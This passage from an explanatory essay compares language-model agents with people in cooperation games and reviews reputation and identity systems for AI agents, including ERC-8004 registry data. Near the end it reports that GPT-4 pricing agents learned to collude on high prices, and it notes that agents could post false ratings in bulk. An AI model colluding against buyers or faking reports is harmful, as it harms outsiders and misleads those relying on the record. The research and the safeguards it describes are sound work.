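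Newer models do not show this generosity in single-round dilemmas. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected, while GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, when cooperation was not an equilibrium, 34% of people cooperated in their first game and 17% in their fifteenth. Within about two years, the typical result changed from models that cooperated more than people to models that cooperated less, although the games differ between these papers.

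Training seems to account for much of a model's opening move. Teo compared each model with and without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised first-round contributions and affected them more than any other setting Teo varied. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated in 60% of episodes without reputation information, compared with 20% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Other studies have found reasoning models less cooperative, so a model's type alone doesn't predict how it will start.

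### Good records and bad ones

In *SODE*, models generally cooperated more with partners that had higher public scores, and the reasoning models discriminated more sharply between partners. People who looked up a partner's record in Camera and Casari's 2018 experiment also discriminated more sharply.

Bad records may affect models more than people. In the same human experiment, a mostly unhelpful record had no detectable effect on participants who paid to see it. By contrast, when Tewolde and colleagues gave models a new partner every round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

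Such harshness can turn a single defection into a long chain. Suppose agents see only a partner's last action, always cooperate after cooperation, and defect 90% of the time after a defection. Each defection then has a 90% chance of making the next partner defect, so one mistake leads to nine more defections on average. At 80% it leads to four, and at 100% the chain never ends. People who give bad records little weight would end the chain sooner, but they would also punish real cheats less.

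The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. However, partners have no history only in the first round, so the difference may reflect a general drop in cooperation after that round. People's cooperation often falls after the first round too. A better test would introduce new partners in the middle of a game.

Neither people nor models seem to gain much from higher-order information, which shows how a partner's own partners behaved. Milinski's participants mostly judged others by what they did, and Tewolde and colleagues' models did no better with the longer records that included this information. The models may have lost track of the relevant entry in a long text.

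### Forgiveness

Fontana and colleagues measured forgiveness by pairing each model with a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 mostly defected when that probability was below about 60%, and its cooperation rose sharply above that level. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated in almost 100% of rounds when the program always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% otherwise.

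An agent that never defects first can produce the same pattern that makes Llama 3 look exploitative in these figures. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects in every later round. It cooperates throughout a game against a program that always cooperates. But a program that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so grim trigger cooperates with it in only about 10% of a 100-round game. Fontana and colleagues found that, of the standard strategies, grim trigger best described Llama 3.

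Human players commonly use grim trigger too, along with the more forgiving tit-for-tat. Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people, especially when the program they played against defected less than 30% of the time. Part of the apparent difference may come from the opponents, because the human players faced opponents who could retaliate, while the program's choices did not depend on the model's. Always defecting would therefore have earned the most against the program.

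The length of the history in the prompt affected one model, Llama 2. Against a program that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when it saw only the last ten rounds, but when it saw the whole history, it drifted back to cooperating and always cooperated after round 50. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not behave differently with a longer history, so Llama 2, an older model, may simply have been worse at reading long prompts.

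### Fixed partners and strangers

Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated much less with strangers who had records than with a fixed partner. They contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and co-authors, in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

The two experiments tested different things, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Dufwenberg and co-authors used a trust game with alternating roles to study "upstream" reciprocity, in which people who have received help then help someone else. A person can do this without knowing the recipient's past, so the 2001 result is little evidence of how people use records.

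Duffy and Ochs's experiment is a much closer match. It used the same prisoner's dilemma as CoopEval, with every payoff multiplied by ten. In this game the average payoff equals 1 plus the rate of cooperation, so CoopEval's averages of 1.77 and 1.41 correspond to 77% and 41%:

| | Fixed partner | Strangers with a first-order record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Duffy and Ochs) | 55% | 17% | 38 points |
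| Models (Tewolde and colleagues) | 77% | 41% | 36 points |

The models cooperated more than people in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions was almost the same for both groups. This agreement is partly luck, since the experiments used different values of δ and different lengths of record, and CoopEval gives early rounds more weight. Still, a simple record was a poor substitute for a fixed partner in this game for both people and models.

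Some smaller models don't distinguish between fixed and shuffled partners. In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used, cooperation was 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. These figures seem to come from a single 100-round run per condition, and in the shuffled version the models played against an agent with no memory. The differences between models are therefore uncertain, but Qwen's identical rates are hard to attribute to chance.

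### The weight of the future

Unlike human participants, earlier models hardly responded to the continuation probability, δ, and neither did the newer models in CoopEval when they played a fixed partner at δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This is the clearest difference that has lasted across model generations.

Experienced people would cooperate much more at δ = 0.9 than at δ = 0.7. An agent does better by cooperating only if enough of the others are conditional cooperators, and the share required falls from 43% to 11% between those two values. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, a fall of that size is associated with about 35 percentage points more cooperation by people's fifteenth game.

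Inexperienced people respond much less to δ, and they may be a fairer comparison because a model in these experiments starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. Letting models play fifteen games and keep a record of how each one ended would show whether they learn to respond to δ as people do.

With new partners and public records, CoopEval's models cooperated more when the game was more likely to end soon (lower δ). Theory predicts the opposite, because a good record is worth less in a shorter game. Inexperience could explain why the models responded weakly to δ, but not why they responded in the wrong direction.

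Some models do respond to whether a game has a fixed end. In Teo's public goods game, the largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the game was open-ended, but smaller models did not. Models may therefore associate open-ended games with cooperation without working out how much a particular δ is worth.

### Change from round to round

People usually contribute less as a public goods game goes on. In the human data Teo used, from a 2008 experiment, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. But at all six model sizes, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

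Teo also told models what the others would contribute on average and asked for a response. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo concludes that models can respond to others when asked but do not revise their expectations during a game.

This doesn't quite follow, because a flat path is compatible with agents that adjust every round. Suppose each agent's contribution depends on the group's last average:

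- Agents that give 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the average stay at 10 if they start there, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.
- Agents that give 2 tokens plus 0.6 of the average fall from 10 to 8, then to 6.8, and eventually approach 5.

Learned agents and human participants respond equally strongly to others, but only the humans' giving declines. The groups differ in how much they give regardless of what others do. The learned agents may simply be more generous on this measure, in which case they could be adjusting just as much as people.

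The largest model also kept contributing in the last round, when people usually cut back. More capable models appear to anticipate the end of a game. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by F. M. Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games, and cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end.

Teo also found that copies of one model chose more alike than people did in a number-guessing game, which may matter more for groups. Mixing different models and settings raised the spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, much closer to the 0.200 for people. Varied groups can start cooperating because some members are willing to go first. If 30% of a group go first and the threshold is 25%, the others gain by joining them. Near-identical agents are more likely to all start together or all hold back.

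### Groups of people and machines

In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a learning program, and sometimes misled them about which it was. When participants believed the program was human, it got them to cooperate more than human partners did, but it lost this advantage when they knew it was a machine. *When Trust Collides* (2025) describes a similar experiment with language-model agents, in which the researchers told some participants they were playing a real person.

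These experiments vary whether people believe their partner is a human or a machine. To learn whether a good record can overcome distrust of machines, researchers would have to show people the same record of a partner's past encounters with others under both labels.

The mix of strategies matters too, because a machine that cooperates with everyone can weaken the incentive to cooperate. Return to the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, where two cooperators expect 10 points each over the whole game. An agent that always defects expects 15 against a partner that never retaliates. Suppose a newcomer plays fixed partners drawn from one of two groups:

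| Group | Newcomer cooperates conditionally | Newcomer always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 40% conditional cooperators, 60% defectors | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 40% conditional cooperators, 30% defectors, 30% unconditional cooperators | 8.2 | 8.8 |

Replacing half the defectors with unconditional cooperators makes everyone better off for now, but it also makes defection the better strategy for the newcomer. A record that identifies each type makes defection more tempting, because a newcomer that cooperates only with the conditional cooperators and defects on everyone else has an expected payoff of 10.0. Models like Qwen 2.5, which cooperated in every round of both of Gao and Raffo's conditions, could be easy to exploit in a group where others can look up how they responded to being cheated.

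## False reports, replaceable identities and harm to outsiders

In most of the experiments above, the experimenters assigned each agent's identity, and a computer kept an accurate record. On an open network, an agent that cheats can return under a new name, and the record often contains only what other agents choose to report. Even an accurate record can harm buyers if it helps sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

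### What a new name has to cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large group whose members can drop their names at any time and return as newcomers. Members meet at random and can see the full history of every name. Each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of members. Each pair plays the donation game with simultaneous choices, c = 1 and b = 2. Two cooperators earn 1 each. If one agent defects on a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

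Suppose that δ is 0.8, so a fifth of the members leave after each round, and that everyone cooperates with newcomers. An honest agent earns 1 per round, for an expected total of 5. An agent that defects in every round and registers a new name each time earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 10. Its defections are recorded accurately, but under names it no longer uses.

Now let every new name cost F:

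- defecting once gains 2 − 1 = 1
- the agent pays F in the next round if it is still there, so the expected cost is 0.8F
- defecting and re-registering pays if 0.8F < 1, that is, if F is below 1.25

The fee has to be somewhat higher than the gain because a fifth of cheats leave before they would have to pay it.

A group without fees can impose the same loss on newcomers by treating them badly. In this scheme, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans sometimes defect on them. At δ = 0.8 in a large group, veterans have to defect about 69% of the time. A newcomer then expects to earn 1.25 less than a veteran in its first round, which is exactly the fee calculated above. Unlike a fee, dues lower the group's total payoff, because each defection leaves the newcomer 2 worse off and the veteran only 1 better off. The average payoff falls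 from 1 to about 0.89, and honest newcomers bear the loss.

Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected does little to spare them in a large group whose members make mistakes. If each of 1,000 members makes a mistake 1% of the time, a typical round has about ten mistakes, so the group would almost always distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large groups with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than dues.

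A fee is hard to set when some members are much richer than others. To deter a member who values money a hundredth as much as the rest, the fee in this example would have to be 125, but poorer members expect to earn only 5 in the whole game and would stay out. The gap could be large among AI agents, since a company running thousands of agents would pay the same fee per name as a hobbyist running one.

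Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in each community. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members defect on anyone using an uncertified name, so nobody gains by using one. This protects people's privacy while preventing them from shedding their records. However, the scheme depends on being able to count people. An operator can copy an AI agent a thousand times, so it is not obvious who or what should get the one identifier.

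### What an agent's record should follow

A record could follow the operator, the deployed copy or the model version. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an "agent instance" as a model set up for a particular user, with its own tools, memory and history of interactions. They distinguish an instance's ID from "identity binding", which links the agent to a person or company. That link could be visible only to authorised parties, for example in a legal dispute. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) likewise proposes IDs for single instances, down to one chat session. These IDs could also include information about other instances of the same kind.

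A record that follows the operator deters cheating best, because the operator profits from it and cannot easily take on a new identity. But such a record is less useful for predicting how a new agent built on a different model will behave.

A record that follows the model version draws on far more encounters, and copies of one model may well behave alike. But such a record only weakly deters operators from cheating. If 1,000 operators share a record equally, an operator that cheats keeps the whole gain and bears a thousandth of the damage to the model's reputation. The developer bears more of that damage and may have a reason to fix the model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a version tag as a partial identifier because every agent from the same release may share it.

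Other agents interact with the deployed copy, which has its own instructions and memory. It is also the easiest of the three to replace, which brings back the problem of agents escaping a bad reputation by taking a new name.

When an operator installs a new model, the old entries in an agent's record are still true, but they become weaker evidence about its next encounter. Suppose that a copy has cooperated in 98% of many recorded encounters before the update, while agents in general cooperate half the time. If an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the new version behaves like the old one, and otherwise expects an average agent, the forecast chance of cooperation is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%. After a second such update, it is about 67%.

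Deleting the record at each update would make matters worse, because an operator could cheat just before an update without lasting damage to its reputation. Carrying the record over without marking the update would let an operator earn a good reputation with a careful model and then switch to one that cheats. It seems better to keep the operator's full history and date every change, so that readers can give less weight to what came before. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an ID with the necessary fields: the operator, the date of the last update, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the model's parameters and software version. The hash changes when the parameters do, though somebody still has to verify that it matches the model being run. It also doesn't show how much behaviour has changed, and new instructions can change an agent's behaviour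 without changing the parameters.

### Why reports lean towards praise

Someone who reports a cheat mostly helps strangers, and the cheat may retaliate. Friedman and Resnick mention that the founder of the auction site eBay had to urge users to leave negative ratings when they were warranted, apparently because users feared getting one in return. Sellers also used inducements. After a mix-up, one sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

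Such pressure distorts the record. Suppose a seller cheats in 20 of 200 trades. All 180 satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, but only 5 of the 20 cheated buyers dare to complain. The record then contains 5 negative ratings out of 185, or 2.7%, although the seller cheated 10% of the time. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the same pressure keeps suppressing complaints. In the stag hunt described earlier, by contrast, the agents whose moves were inverted were chosen at random, with no motive behind the errors.

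Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) conclude in *Engineering Trust* that retaliation and mutual favours distort ratings and so reduce trust and trade. They also conclude that platforms can limit the damage by changing how feedback reaches the two sides. For example, a platform can withhold both ratings until both parties have submitted theirs, so that neither can answer the other's rating with its own. In their laboratory experiments, which were modelled on rating patterns from eBay and other platforms, changes to the flow of feedback led to more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade.

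An AI agent may not fear retaliation as a person does, but if it is instructed to protect its operator's rating, it has the same reason not to complain. Agents can also write false reports in bulk at almost no cost, which makes invented praise a larger problem than missing complaints.

### Registries for AI agents in October 2026

Most identity systems for agents are still proposals. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first adopters gain little. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cerf, one of the internet's founding engineers, was joining a project to build a durable identity layer that shows who is behind an agent. Identifying that party deters cheating only if they face consequences, and *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework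 for autonomous agents.

The main system already in wide use is ERC-8004, a set of public registries on Ethereum and other blockchains (ledgers that no single company controls). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
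- The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

The official page still marked it as a draft when last archived. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) also calls it a proposed standard, and puts the number of agent identities on blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

An ERC-8004 identity is a token whose owner can sell it or change the file it links to. Ratings refer to the identity number, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. The same agent can also have several records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum post, describes its author's agent, which is on three blockchains and has three identity numbers and three separate scores.

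Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
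| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many working agents there are. Ratings are also hard to interpret, because between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account.

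The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contracts accept almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Readers can follow the specification's advice and average only the ratings from reviewers they trust, but they first have to identify those reviewers.

The share of coordinated reviewers is less certain than the other figures. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This suggests a common owner but does not prove one, since a platform might fund accounts for many independent users. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all the flagged ratings inflated scores.

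In an earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepts a task signs an authorisation for the client to rate it. That would have stopped strangers from posting ratings, though an agent could still authorise accounts it controlled or refuse to authorise a client it meant to cheat. In the deployed contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied, reviewers need no authorisation. They also found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of the validation registry, which is designed to check the work itself.

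Xiong and colleagues measured how cheaply someone can manipulate a score, but not whether manipulation caused losses or whether an unmanipulated score led agents to keep more agreements. No study of ERC-8004 discussed here compares how the same agents behave with and without a registry. The evidence that records change behaviour comes from laboratory experiments and simulations, where the records were mostly accurate.

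### Limiting losses instead of trusting scores

Zhang and colleagues try to limit the losses a false reputation can cause. In AgentValve, each agent limits how much it will risk on particular others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these limits with enough room left. Suppose honest agents extend two links to a dishonest group, each with a limit of 10 units. The group can then put at most 20 units of honest agents' money at risk at any one time, even if it creates thousands of false identities that vouch for one another.

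A payment reserves room on every link it uses. A good or neutral report frees that room, and a bad report uses it up permanently. Dishonest buyers could exploit this by filing false complaints to exhaust honest agents' limits. The system therefore gives them links into the honest group only after they have paid honest sellers and reported good service, and a false complaint uses up those links too. This limits the harm they can do to a fixed multiple of what they have paid.

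In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the bound, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. These tests used past blockchain transactions and synthetic payments, so they show that the accounting works but not how trading agents would respond to it. New sellers pay a fee for their first link, much as newcomers do in Friedman and Resnick's model.

### When cooperation hurts buyers

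Cooperation can benefit a group while harming people outside it, an effect the games so far left out. For example, the 2, 0, 3, 1 dilemma can describe two sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Together, the sellers earn 2 more per round when both keep prices high than when both set them low, and buyers pay for this. A record of past prices makes high prices easier to sustain because each seller can see when the other has cut its price and respond by cutting its own.

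In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed that simple learning algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. They had Q-learning agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, where each could see the prices from the previous round. The agents learned to charge well above the competitive price and earned most of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The agents had learned conditional cooperation with a mild punishment from price histories alone. Training took a very long time, which would be difficult for real sellers to sustain in a live market.

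Language models don't need that training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave agents based on GPT-4 a similar pricing task, with a history of past prices and an instruction to pursue long-run profit. Pairs of agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. When the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. These comparisons changed only the wording of the instructions, so they don't show how much the price history contributed.

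*Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways of preventing such behaviour among language-model agents that choose how much to sell, which affects prices indirectly. Written instructions not to collude did not reliably help. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when a supervising program looked for signs of coordination and applied penalties announced in advance. The program's log of evidence is also a record of behaviour, but it is used to protect buyers rather than to help sellers hold each other to high prices.

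In one real case, a public record apparently raised prices. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard later found that average prices had risen by 15% to 20% within a year. Higher demand and limited capacity explained little of the increase, and the three researchers concluded that publication had weakened competition.

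Would a delay have helped? Suppose that a seller's rival sees a price cut only L rounds later and then charges the low price for good. The seller that cuts its price earns 3 for L rounds and 1 after that. Keeping prices high is at least as good if:

- 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L/(1 − δ)
- multiply by (1 − δ): 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ^L
- so δ^L ≥ 1/2

With L = 1, this is the condition for the ordinary repeated dilemma. At δ = 0.8, high prices can survive a delay of three rounds but not four. Sellers that change prices frequently have a δ much closer to 1, because little time passes between rounds. At δ = 0.999 per hour, the delay has to be 693 hours, or about 29 days, to rule out high prices, so a delay of a day or two would have almost no effect.

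Delay works only when sellers have no other way of learning what their rivals charge. It could have worked for concrete, where each buyer negotiates a price in private, but not for prices on a public website, which customers need to see and rivals can also read. Sellers may also infer a rival's price cut from a sudden drop in their own sales, unless demand varies enough to hide it. Hiding past prices will not always bring prices down, because high prices do not always depend on punishment. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors showed in 2024 that high prices can arise between algorithms that make no threats.

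Whether to publish a record therefore depends on who gains from the behaviour it supports. Records of fraud, late delivery or poor work protect buyers and other outsiders, and buyers also need to see current offers. Hiding records, or delaying them for a long time, serves the public better when they let competitors check whether each is keeping to a common price, a division of customers or an agreement about who will win a contract. A competition authority should still be able to see those records in full and without delay, because hiding them from everybody would protect sellers who found another way to collude.
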